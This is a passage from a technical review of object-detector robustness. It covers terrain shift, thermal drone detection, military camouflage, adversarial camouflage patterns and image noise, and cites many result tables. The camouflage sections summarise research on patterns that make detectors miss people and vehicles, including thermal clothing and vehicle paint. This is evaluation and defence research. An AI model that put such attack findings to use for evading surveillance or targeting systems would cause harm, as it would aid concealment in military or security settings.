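Misclassification caused most of the drop in performance when Al-Emadi and colleagues moved detectors from the tropics to the dry zone. This agrees with the camera-trap result that classification degrades more than localization. Training Grounding DINO on two zones raised its score on the third in every case, for example from 7.1 to 9.3 on temperate images, but also increased the amount of training data.

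The same benchmark has two tests in which the detector must find buildings in disaster areas and label them as damaged or undamaged. Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 on floods in the United States after training there and 1.8 after training on floods in India. The same change in training data lowered Grounding DINO's score from 31.3 to 10.8. In the other test, between four hurricanes in North America, the six detectors lost 53% to 86% of their scores, more than most of them lost between climate zones on different continents. The size of a drop is therefore a poor guide to how different two landscapes are. Judging damage is also a different task from finding vehicles, and Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect errors in the labels for one of the hurricanes.

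### Thermal drones against different backgrounds

A thermal camera relies on differences in temperature. When a drone is about as warm as the wall behind it, the two have nearly the same brightness in the picture. This is called thermal crossover.

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured its effect on YOLOv8l, a large YOLO model. They used labels from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CST Anti-UAV*, a collection of 220 thermal videos of mostly tiny drones. An annotator marked every frame for several conditions, including these three:

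- Thermal crossover: the drone's temperature is similar to that of its surroundings or of other objects.
- Dynamic background clutter: the background around the drone is changing.
- Complex dynamic background: the background contains several moving objects other than the drone, such as cars or pedestrians.

The table compares drones with and without each condition. The missed share uses a confidence threshold of 0.25.

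| Condition | mAP50 without | mAP50 with | Missed without | Missed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal crossover | 0.868 | 0.643 | 38% | 65% |
| Dynamic background clutter | 0.748 | 0.670 | 53% | 60% |
| Complex dynamic background | 0.770 | 0.614 | 49% | 72% |

The presence of thermal crossover lowered both scores the most, and it affects more than half of the drones in the collection. The six other YOLO models in the study showed the same pattern. Changing backgrounds lowered the scores the least, perhaps because Xie and colleagues designed the labels for tracking. YOLOv8l processes one frame at a time, so movement affects its detections only through what a single frame shows. Scenes with many moving objects are often streets, which are cluttered even when nothing moves.

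Lenhard and colleagues also split the scores by the type of background in each video.

| Background | mAP50 | Missed | Share of training frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.978 | 12% | 9% |
| Sky | 0.951 | 22% | 7% |
| Jungle | 0.772 | 58% | 4% |
| Mountains | 0.739 | 51% | 16% |
| Urban areas | 0.602 | 68% | 21% |
| Buildings | 0.565 | 64% | 43% |

The model performed much better against plain backgrounds than cluttered ones. It scored poorly against buildings even though they were the background in 43% of the training frames, so a shortage of training images cannot explain the result. Building backgrounds also produced the most false detections, partly because the model misclassified aircraft as drones.

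The 0.25 confidence threshold accounts for many of the misses in the jungle. An mAP50 of 0.772 means that at least about 77% of the drones had a matching box at some confidence, but only 42% had one above the threshold.

The exact ranking of backgrounds is less reliable than the gap between plain and cluttered ones, because the test set has only 60 videos and its water frames would fill only about four videos of average length. Drone size also has a large effect. The model missed 71% of the drones smaller than 64 square pixels and 34% of those between 256 and 1,024. If the urban drones were also farther away, distance would explain part of their low score. Lenhard and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the labelled conditions from the properties of the drone and its surroundings.

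Comparisons within a video avoid some of these problems. In the mountain videos, the model found drones more reliably against the sky than against forested slopes, with the same camera on the same day. In the building videos, most of the drones that all seven models missed were in front of the façade, where the annotator had usually marked thermal crossover. Some of the missed drones there had no such mark, so the building's structure may also matter, or a yes-or-no label may be too coarse to capture low contrast.

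### What else changes with the place

A new site usually brings a new camera. Even the camera traps differed, with some using infrared at night and others a white flash. Lenhard and colleagues estimated the camera's effect from flights filmed by two thermal cameras, an InfraTec and a FLIR. On InfraTec pictures, a detector trained on that camera scored an mAP of 0.690 at an IoU threshold of 0.25, while one trained on the FLIR scored 0.459, a third less. On FLIR pictures the loss from training on the other camera was negligible, from 0.625 to 0.614. The cameras had different viewpoints and fields of view, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a drop of a third can occur without any change of terrain.

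*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because the species are unfamiliar as well as the background. *WildIng* (2026) adds a change of continent to the test by using the camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest and others from the Serengeti. This helps a biologist who wants to know whether a model will work in Africa, but it does little to isolate the effect of the savanna itself.

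*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) scaled all its aerial pictures to 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so a car of a given length covers the same number of pixels everywhere. Road layouts, vehicle types and lighting still differed between places. On pictures of Utah, YOLOv8 reached an AP50 of 62.9 after training on pictures from New Zealand and 71.4 after training on the more varied DOTA collection, while YOLOv5 reached 63.2 and 57.6. The better training set depended on the model, so similarity of terrain does not by itself explain the results.

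### Generated and rendered scenes

Researchers cannot change the terrain around a real city street, so some generate images by computer. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used Google's Imagen 3 to produce 5,453 aerial views in nine types of scene. They made some by editing one attribute of an existing image, such as the season, and instructing the model to preserve the rest.

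They trained three detector designs on each of three real image collections and tested the resulting nine detectors on the generated views. All nine scored below their overall average on urban scenes, seven did on industrial scenes, and two did on deserts. Adding about 2,000 real pictures of each weak scene type to the training data raised AP50 in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures instead often made Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 worse.

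The labels may exaggerate the urban weakness. Two vision-language models proposed the boxes, and a person accepted or rejected each one but did not add any. A vehicle that both models missed has no label, so detecting it counts as a false positive. Such vehicles are probably most common on crowded city streets. Panev and colleagues also used the generated views to measure the gains from extra training, so those gains do not show an improvement on real cities. They compare groups of pictures by scene type rather than each picture with its edited version, which would have come closest to testing the same object on different terrain.

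*MODD-λ*, a virtual dataset for unmanned vehicles, points out that combat images are scarce and sensitive, which gives military researchers another reason to use artificial scenes. *PADetBench* (2024), a simulated benchmark for physical attacks on detectors, adds that weather, viewing angle and location are hard to match in real trials.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Object Detection Based on Near-Real Military Scenes*, rendered 11,000 overhead pictures with a simulated camera. They varied the illumination, weather, camera angle and scale of the scene, and tested several detection algorithms meant for drones. Rendering lets a tester change one of these factors without moving any vehicles. Terrain is not one of the four factors, although a style-transfer module can repaint a single picture to resemble other environments. Repainting is more useful for testing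 the effect of contrast than the effect of cover, because it changes colour and texture but does not put a tank behind a ridge.

Zhang and colleagues give each algorithm an adaptability score for each environment, based on both detection quality and speed. Speed matters on a drone, but combining the two makes it harder to see the effect of the environment, because a detector's speed can offset missed vehicles in the score. Separate AP or recall figures for each environment would show the drop in detection quality directly.

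## Camouflage

Camouflage originally meant making an object hard for people to see. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used the word for surface patterns that a computer optimises to make an object detector fail. The two kinds work differently, so a detector's score against one is a poor predictor of its score against the other.

### Hiding from people and misleading a model

Ordinary camouflage removes visual information about an object. Paint in the colours of the terrain lowers its contrast, bold patches break up its outline, and branches or nets cover identifying parts such as a tank's gun barrel and wheels. *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023) automatically measures how closely an object resembles its background and how visible its boundary is. The combined score agreed closely with human rankings on two sets of images. Detectors also rely on contrast, outlines and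 parts, so camouflage made for human eyes can hide objects from them.

Adversarial camouflage adds features to an object's appearance that lead a model to give it a low confidence score or the wrong label. The pattern need not hide the object from people, and may even attract attention. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that most of the patterns it tested were easier to detect than the vehicles they covered, once a detector was trained to find them. An opponent who knows about such a pattern could use it to find the vehicle.

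Some newer patterns are meant to fool both people and detectors, but the evidence is mostly digital. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) keeps to the colours of conventional woodland, urban and desert camouflage. Its patterns reduced detection of people by YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 in edited images, but it explicitly makes no claim of physical stealth. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) blends vehicles into their surroundings without modelling three-dimensional shape, material or changes of viewpoint. *VFACamou* (2026) reports natural-looking wearable patterns that make several detectors less likely to find the wearer, even as viewpoint, pose and light change.

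### Military vehicles under foliage and nets

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary camouflage lowers a detector's score. They trained a version of Grounding DINO on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes, and tested it on 303 web photographs of real camouflaged vehicles. Foliage covers the vehicles in 93 of the test photographs, netting in 141, and multi-spectral camouflage in 69. Multi-spectral camouflage is designed to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye.

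The detector's mAP, averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Both figures cover only seven of the 15 classes, because Stein and colleagues had no camouflaged photographs of the other eight. The two sets also contain different photographs, so background and viewpoint may account for part of the drop.

Most of the vehicles were still clearly visible, since the pictures are mainly close-ups taken from the ground. The difficulty was in classifying them, because six of the seven classes have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks, and camouflage covers the details that distinguish them. The 30-point drop therefore probably comes largely from misclassification, so it is weak evidence of how well a detector would find a hidden tank at the edge of a distant wood.

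#### Training on generated camouflage

Stein and colleagues then tried to prepare the detector for camouflage without training it on any real examples. They used two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage to the training photographs, and mixed 1,080 edited images with the real ones. As a control, they laid black bars across the photographs to hide parts of the vehicles without imitating camouflage. The table gives mAP, averaged over three training runs. Edited images make up a quarter of the training mix unless stated otherwise.

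| Added training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned, half the mix | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

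Training on Qwen's images raised mAP by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. Across all the camouflaged pictures, mAP rose by 13.1 points, a little under half of the drop caused by camouflage. Training with the black bars alone raised it by 5.8 points, so part of the benefit seems to come from training on partly hidden vehicles.

The same training made the detector worse on multi-spectral camouflage, which Qwen did not draw convincingly. Stein and colleagues report a gain of 4.4 points on this type of camouflage with a separate detector. For that detector, they fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images showing multi-spectral camouflage, then raised the share of edited images to half. That detector did worse on foliage and netting, so no single detector achieved all three gains.

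The 4.4-point gain is also less certain than the others. With black bars in half the training images, the detector scored 77.3 on multi-spectral camouflage, only 2.5 points lower, and its scores varied by more than that between runs. The multi-spectral test is probably easier, because it has only four classes and leaves out the PzH 2000 and the M109, two self-propelled howitzers that are easy to confuse.

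Generated images helped only as a supplement. A detector trained entirely on Flux's images scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones, apparently because it learned to recognise traces of the editing. Stein and colleagues had no camouflaged validation images and seem to have picked the best mix from the test results, which would make the gains look slightly larger than they are. They also tested only one detector design.

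### Noise and fog on pictures of camouflaged animals

Image damage and camouflage can occur together. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) applies eight corruptions at five severities to 2,026 test images from COD10K, a collection of images of camouflaged objects, mostly animals. Finding these objects is called camouflaged object detection, but the models mark every pixel that belongs to the object, producing a mask, instead of drawing a box around it.

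The main score is the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted mask P with the annotator's mask G:

Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Suppose an insect covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 800, of which 600 are on the insect. Dice is 1,200 / 1,800, or 0.67, and IoU is 600 / 1,200, or 0.50. Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of masks, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

The table gives Dice scores, averaged over the five severities, for two models. SINet-v2 was the best of the existing models on clean pictures, and RobustCODLite is a smaller model that Sayem designed.

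| Corruption | SINet-v2 | RobustCODLite |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.734 | 0.685 |
| lower brightness | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| fog | 0.730 | 0.675 |
| lower contrast | 0.729 | 0.663 |
| JPEG compression | 0.636 | 0.626 |
| rain | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| motion blur | 0.549 | 0.614 |

Gaussian noise lowered SINet-v2's score by 23%, while fog hardly changed it. The fog is a uniform white overlay, so the animal's faint edge stays as strong as before relative to its surroundings. Noise adds new differences in brightness. If a moth is only ten brightness levels darker than the bark, noise at the strongest setting, a standard deviation of 40, can easily hide its edge.

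Real fog may still impair detection, because even the strongest fog setting leaves 56% of the contrast and is far milder than the fog in the drone test by Levy Birkental and colleagues. The darkened pictures also lack the noise of real photographs taken in the dark.

RobustCODLite kept 92% of its clean-image score under corruption and SINet-v2 kept 88%, but Sayem had trained RobustCODLite on the same eight corruptions. Without that training it kept 86.5%, so its design alone gave it no advantage over SINet-v2. Finding out whether camouflage makes noise more harmful would require the same test on uncamouflaged objects, which Sayem did not run. Slightly ragged outlines in every picture could also produce the same average Dice score as complete misses in some.

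### Adversarial patterns on simulated cars

Adversarial patterns are hard to compare outdoors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car drove towards a person holding either a blank sheet or a printed pattern. The researchers used the same car, camera and person each time, but could not exactly repeat the background, weather, light or positions. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person when they held the blank sheet. When they held the pattern, it missed them for more than two seconds before the car reached them. This effect is large enough to be visible despite some variation between recordings, but a difference of a few points between two patterns would not be.

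*PADetBench* addresses this problem by applying each pattern to the same virtual objects in CARLA, a driving simulator. The weather, sun, camera position and street are then identical for every pattern. It tests 23 attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations, and includes both unpainted objects and objects with random patterns for comparison. Its main measure is recall, because these attacks mostly aim to make the detector miss something. The attack success rate is the share of the original score that the attack removes:

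ASR = 1 − (score with the pattern / score without it)

Patterns on vehicles lowered average recall by up to 50%, while patterns on people lowered it by less than 20%. One reason may be that vehicle patterns usually account for the object's three-dimensional shape, while many patterns for people are flat patches. Most attacks had little effect on newer detectors such as RTMDet and the recent YOLO models. The attacks were also less effective than in their original papers, which *PADetBench* attributes to these stronger detectors and to its wider range of conditions.

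#### Random patterns as a control

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tested published patterns in a newer simulator with nine weather and lighting settings and five camera paths. The table gives DETR's AP50 for a virtual Audi with its original paint, a random pattern, three published patterns (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) and a pattern the team computed against DETR. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. The first three columns give results for a fixed, raised camera, and the other three give results for clear midday light.

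| Surface | Noon | Night | Heavy fog | Fixed front view | Flyover | Wide circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Computed against DETR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

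The random pattern hid the car completely at night and in heavy fog, so CAMOU's success at night is not evidence that its optimisation worked. During the flyover, the random pattern was more effective than every optimised pattern except RAUCA. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, random patterns made little difference to the detectors. The effect evidently depends on the detector and the conditions, so each test needs its own random control.

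No pattern hid the car throughout a moving camera's path. The pattern computed against DETR hid the car completely from the raised camera in all nine weather settings but barely hid it when the camera circled at a distance. Many of the weather scores are exactly 0 or 1, probably because a fixed camera always records the same side of the car, which makes each score close to a single yes or no. These scores are a poor basis for general claims about weather.

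In a separate experiment, Phute and colleagues computed new patterns for 100 combinations of object, detector, weather and camera path. They excluded 14 in which the detector missed even the unpainted object, and the attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86. It worked on all eight traffic lights but on only one of ten pedestrians and none of ten fire hydrants, perhaps because detectors recognise both mainly by their outlines. The choice of detector made no significant difference.

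#### Weather, distance and camera height

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, photographed a virtual car from all sides. With the car's original paint, YOLOv3's AP50 was between 79 and 94 in five weather and lighting conditions. With their camouflage pattern, it was between 2 and 5, and it stayed below 4 at distances from 5 to 15 metres. With an earlier pattern, RAUCA, AP50 varied more with the light and was 13 at sunset and 30 at noon.

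Camera height mattered more. From ground level, YOLOv3 scored 12.5 against the new pattern and 38.7 against RAUCA, while from 15 degrees above it scored 0 and 9.9. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which are visible from ground level, carry no pattern and are a strong cue. High views also exaggerate the attack's effect, since the detector scored only 45 on the unpainted car at 60 degrees. The results by distance, height and detector appear to come from sunset scenes, the light in which RAUCA and two other earlier patterns worked best.

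### Adversarial clothing in thermal images

Clothing is easier to test at full size than a car. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, filmed eight volunteers with a thermal camera as they turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres away. Each volunteer wore three outfits: ordinary clothes, clothes with a random thermal pattern and clothes with an optimised one. The researchers ran YOLOv9 on 6,000 frames and measured the share of people it missed.

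| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Random pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Optimised pattern | 80% | 77% |

The random pattern accounts for part of the effect, but optimisation added more than 50 percentage points. These figures depend on a fairly high confidence threshold of 0.7. At lower thresholds the detector missed fewer people, although the optimised pattern was still the most effective in simulation.

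The weather made little difference, with 78% missed in sunshine, 76% under cloud and 75% in fog. Thermal radiation passes through some fog, and Zhu and colleagues do not give the visibility, so the fog may have been light. They suggest that the pattern fades above 30 °C, when its temperature approaches that of the body. The same loss of thermal contrast hides drones against warm walls, but here it helps the detector. The effect also weakened quickly beyond 8 metres. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the share missed dropped from 81% to 61%.

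The clothing was much less effective against other models. The pattern optimised against YOLOv9 hid people from YOLOv8 in 50% of cases and from DINO in 19%. A version optimised against several detectors raised these figures to 68% and 57%. Using a model the attacker has never seen therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### Scale models, older detectors and few viewpoints

Researchers usually test vehicle patterns on toy or model cars, which are cheap to cover and safe to film. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) put a 1:20 model on a turntable in front of one fixed camera. In the US Army technical note *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, Yu and Chopra used a smartphone to photograph 1:35 plastic models of a Bradley fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier.

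A model car can show whether a camouflage pattern still works when it is printed and photographed through a real lens in real light. The model keeps the vehicle's shape, and a close camera can make it cover as many pixels as a full-size car would. However, a photo taken from half a metre away lacks the haze that a longer distance can add, and a printed sticker may reflect light differently from car paint. The background is also likely to be out of scale.

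Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests in *R-PGA*. They applied six patterns to a 1:24 scale model of an Audi and took about 1,200 pictures of each. The table gives YOLOv3's AP50.

| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GRAC | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
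| RAUCA-E2E | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

All six patterns worked worst in low light. The one by Liang and colleagues, which had reduced YOLOv3's AP50 to about 2 in simulated night scenes, had little effect. Three of that pattern's creators also worked on *R-PGA*, so this was not a hostile retest. The car model and lighting were different, but the gap is too large to ignore. By contrast, CAMOU and FCA failed at noon and succeeded at night in the simulator used by Phute and colleagues. Simulated darkness does not yet reliably predict how a pattern performs in dim light.

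Lou and colleagues attribute such failures to simulators that oversimplify light and materials. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that its pattern had lower success rates on a 1:18 scale model (66% to 73%) than in the CARLA simulator. It similarly attributes the drop to a mismatch between CARLA's scenes and the place where the team took the photographs.

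Another weakness is the narrow range of viewpoints. Lou and colleagues photographed the model from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car, at downward angles of 30 and 60 degrees. A camera in a following car looks down by only a few degrees and needs to detect the vehicle from much farther away. The test therefore omits the low views in which Liang and colleagues found patterns least effective. Its results are more relevant to a camera on a pole or a low-flying drone than to one in a car.

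Results against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, can greatly exaggerate the threat to newer detectors. In simulation, the R-PGA pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 0.53 to 0.02. With the same pattern, AP50 fell only from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector. YOLOv3 also did poorly on the unpainted virtual car, although it scored 0.91 on the real model. Steep camera angles and the unfamiliar look of simulated images probably explain part of that difference.

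Lou and colleagues computed the pattern against YOLOv3, so the better scores of DINO and GLIP do not prove that these detectors are immune. An attacker with access to DINO could compute a pattern against it. Testing a newer detector properly therefore requires one pattern made for another model and one made for the detector itself. The first represents an attacker who does not know the system.

A few tests use real cars. For *ARMOR* (2026), researchers printed a pattern and stuck it to the roof of a car in a side street. The printed pattern was nearly as effective against an aerial detector as the digital version, despite its lower resolution and the changing light. To add motion blur, they switched to palm-sized toy cars, because driving a real car fast enough in such a small space would have been dangerous.

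## Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise

Testers usually imitate errors in the sensor and the data link with one of two formulas.

### How testers add noise

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value I:

I′ = clip(I + n), with n drawn from N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About two thirds of the values change by less than σ, and 95% by less than 2σ.

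Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels alone and turns a random share p of them black or white. For each pixel, the program draws a number r between 0 and 1:

I′ = 0 if r < p/2; I′ = 255 if p/2 ≤ r < p; otherwise I′ = I

Some programs store pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so σ is hard to interpret without its scale. A σ of 0.08 on the first scale equals 20.4 on the second.

Programs also differ in how they apply the noise to colour channels. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper*, a tool for altering training images, changes a pixel's red, green and blue values together, which gives black and white dots. The impulse noise in ImageNet-C alters each channel independently, which gives coloured dots. With p at 5%, the first method alters 5% of the pixels, and the second alters at least one channel in 14% of them.

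Clipping keeps pixel values valid by setting negative values to 0 and values above 255 to 255. This makes Gaussian noise weaker and lopsided in very dark and very bright areas. With σ = 28.5, for example, half the pixels in a black area stay black and the area becomes 11 levels brighter on average. The widely used skimage function *random_noise* clips by default. Without clipping, 8-bit values can wrap around when noise is added, so that −5 becomes 251 and a dark pixel turns almost white.

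### What each noise stands for

Gaussian noise mainly models the sensor's read noise, not shot noise, which increases with the amount of light. Salt-and-pepper noise models bit errors in the data link and dead or stuck pixels.

Gaussian noise is a poor imitation of the noise in a finished photograph because it leaves out the effects of the camera's processing. On most colour sensors, each pixel measures only red, green or blue, and the camera estimates the other two values from neighbouring pixels. This spreads one pixel's error into a small coloured blotch. The camera then usually smooths, sharpens and compresses the picture. Testers mostly add noise to the finished picture, giving each pixel an independent error. The resulting fine grain is easier to average away than blotches but contains more false detail, so simulated noise could be easier or harder for a detector than real noise.

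Salt-and-pepper noise is even less realistic than Gaussian noise. It turns a new random set of pixels black or white in every frame, which doesn't closely resemble the effects of bit errors or dead pixels. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit value changes it by a power of two from 1 to 128, and five of the eight possible changes are 16 levels or less. In a compressed image, one wrong bit can corrupt a whole block of pixels. Dead pixels stay in the same place from frame to frame, and many cameras fill in the known ones from their neighbours.

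### Equal error, different pictures

Mean squared error (MSE) is the usual measure of how much noise has changed a picture. For n pixel values, it is the average of the squared changes:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (I′ᵢ − Iᵢ)²

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the MSE with the square of the largest possible value, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means less noise, and halving the mean squared error (MSE) raises it by about 3 dB. Suppose a tester alters a grey image, with every pixel at 127.5, in three ways. One is salt-and-pepper noise on 5% of the pixels, half white and half black, which is the default in *SaltAndPepperNoisePerturber* from the robustness-testing toolkit nrtk.

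| | 5% salt-and-pepper | Gaussian, σ = 28.5 | Add 28.5 to every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Average size of a change | 127.5 | 23 | 28.5 |
| MSE | 813 | 812 | 812 |
| PSNR | 19.0 dB | 19.0 dB | 19.0 dB |

The first picture is clean grey with scattered dots, the second is grainy all over, and the third is just a lighter grey, but all three have the same PSNR.

The PSNR of salt-and-pepper noise also depends on the image. On a black image, pepper changes nothing and salt changes each affected pixel by 255, so the same 5% noise gives 16.0 dB.

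PSNR is still useful for comparing the severity levels of two types of noise. The table below uses the settings from the yamle software library's adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. The PSNR values are calculated for the same grey image and include the effect of clipping.

| Severity | Gaussian σ (0–1) | Gaussian σ (0–255) | PSNR | Impulse share | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 21.9 dB | 3% | 21.2 dB |
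| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 18.4 dB | 6% | 18.2 dB |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 14.9 dB | 9% | 16.5 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 12.1 dB | 17% | 13.7 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 10.0 dB | 27% | 11.7 dB |

The two noises are almost equally strong at severity 2. From severity 3 upwards, the Gaussian noise is stronger by about 1.6 dB.

### How noise passes through a network

A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the grid by their weights and adds up the results. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation:

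σ_out = σ √(Σ w²)

A classic edge filter is a 3 by 3 grid with the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Many of the filters that detectors learn in their first layers resemble it. At an edge where the brightness rises by 20 levels, the filter gives 4 × 20 = 80. Gaussian noise with σ = 28.5 adds random responses with a standard deviation of 28.5 × √12 = 99, enough to hide the edge.

The salt-and-pepper noise has the same standard deviation but alters only 5% of the pixels. Only six of the filter's nine weights are non-zero, so at 74% of positions no altered pixel affects the sum and the response is correct. At most of the others, a single altered pixel produces a response of about 128 or 255, much stronger than the real edge. Adding 28.5 to every pixel does not change this filter's response, because its weights sum to zero.

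Many networks then use pooling, which merges each small block of values into one. Average pooling over 2 by 2 blocks halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block, so it tends to keep upward errors and discard downward ones. Applied directly to the grey test image, it would raise the average brightness of the Gaussian version by about 29 levels and increase the share of white dots from 2.5% to nearly 10%. Many newer detectors shrink the image with convolutions instead, which have no built-in bias toward high values.

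As with shot noise in dim light, a large object gives the network more pixels to average, and averaging over n pixels divides independent noise by √n. Suppose an object is five levels brighter than its background and σ is 28.5. Over 100 by 100 pixels, the noise in the average is 0.3 levels, so the difference stands out. Over 10 by 10 pixels, the noise is 2.9 levels, and the difference is less than twice that. A real network also relies on edges and texture, which it cannot average as much, but a small object has less of both.

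A network can also process coarse and fine versions of an image side by side, so it does not depend on fine detail alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested one such image classifier, a Multigrid network. It did noticeably better than a ResNet on noisy images, but its error on clean images was slightly higher than ResNet-50's (24.6% against 23.9%).

### Pixel error is a poor guide to damage

Michaelis and colleagues found on Pascal-C that the size of the pixel changes is a poor predictor of damage. For each corruption, they compared the root mean square error with the share of its clean score that Faster R-CNN kept. The correlation was +0.45, so the detector tended to keep more of its score under corruptions that changed the pixels more.

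They explain this by local structure. Fog and brightness change the whole picture but leave the differences between neighbouring pixels largely intact, as in the third version of the grey image. Impulse noise changes few pixels but does drastic harm, though the number of changed pixels is small only at the lower severities. Because the program treats each channel separately, the noise alters at least one channel in 9% of pixels at severity 1 and in 61% at severity 5.

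Michaelis and colleagues also tried structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. It correlated with the share of the score kept at 0.48, in the expected direction, and they conclude that it reflects the damage better. But neither measure predicts the damage well. SSIM accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between corruptions, and with only 15 corruptions, correlations this weak could be due to chance. Testers therefore still have to run a detector to find out how much a kind of noise harms it.

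### Detector scores under noise

#### Small and large objects in surveillance pictures

Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *OD-VIRAT*, tested five families of detectors on 2,786 images from surveillance cameras, mostly on rooftops. They applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion at five severities. The table shows one model from each family, with its mAP for small and large objects on clean images and averaged over the four corruptions.

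| Detector | Small, clean | Small, corrupted | Loss | Large, clean | Large, corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable-DETR, two-stage | 64.9 | 30.7 | 53% | 97.5 | 87.0 | 11% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 39% | 96.7 | 71.9 | 26% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 37% | 90.8 | 63.3 | 30% |
| RTMDet Large | 30.8 | 23.6 | 23% | 92.0 | 79.1 | 14% |
| YOLOX Large | 36.1 | 28.9 | 20% | 80.0 | 57.9 | 28% |

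Of the five detectors, all but YOLOX lost a larger share of their score on small objects, as expected from the averaging argument. The averages include three corruptions that are not noise, so they support the argument only indirectly.

Ullah and colleagues report that Gaussian noise alone, at severity 5, cut the scores of RetinaNet and Deformable-DETR to about a third. DETR's scores fell below 10 on every measure, but motion blur also contributed to that result. YOLOX's scores fell to about a third at severity 4 and a quarter at severity 5 under what the paper calls "Gaussian blur", which probably means Gaussian noise because the test did not include Gaussian blur. RTMDet's scores fell most under motion blur.

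#### Infrared images

*WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison of the two noises. It corrupts two collections of infrared pictures: LLVIP, which shows pedestrians from surveillance cameras, and FLIR, which comes from a camera on a car. The paper caps FLIR at severity 2 because its pictures are already compressed and severity 5 damaged them too much. The table gives AP50 for a Faster R-CNN pre-trained on COCO and fine-tuned on clean infrared pictures.

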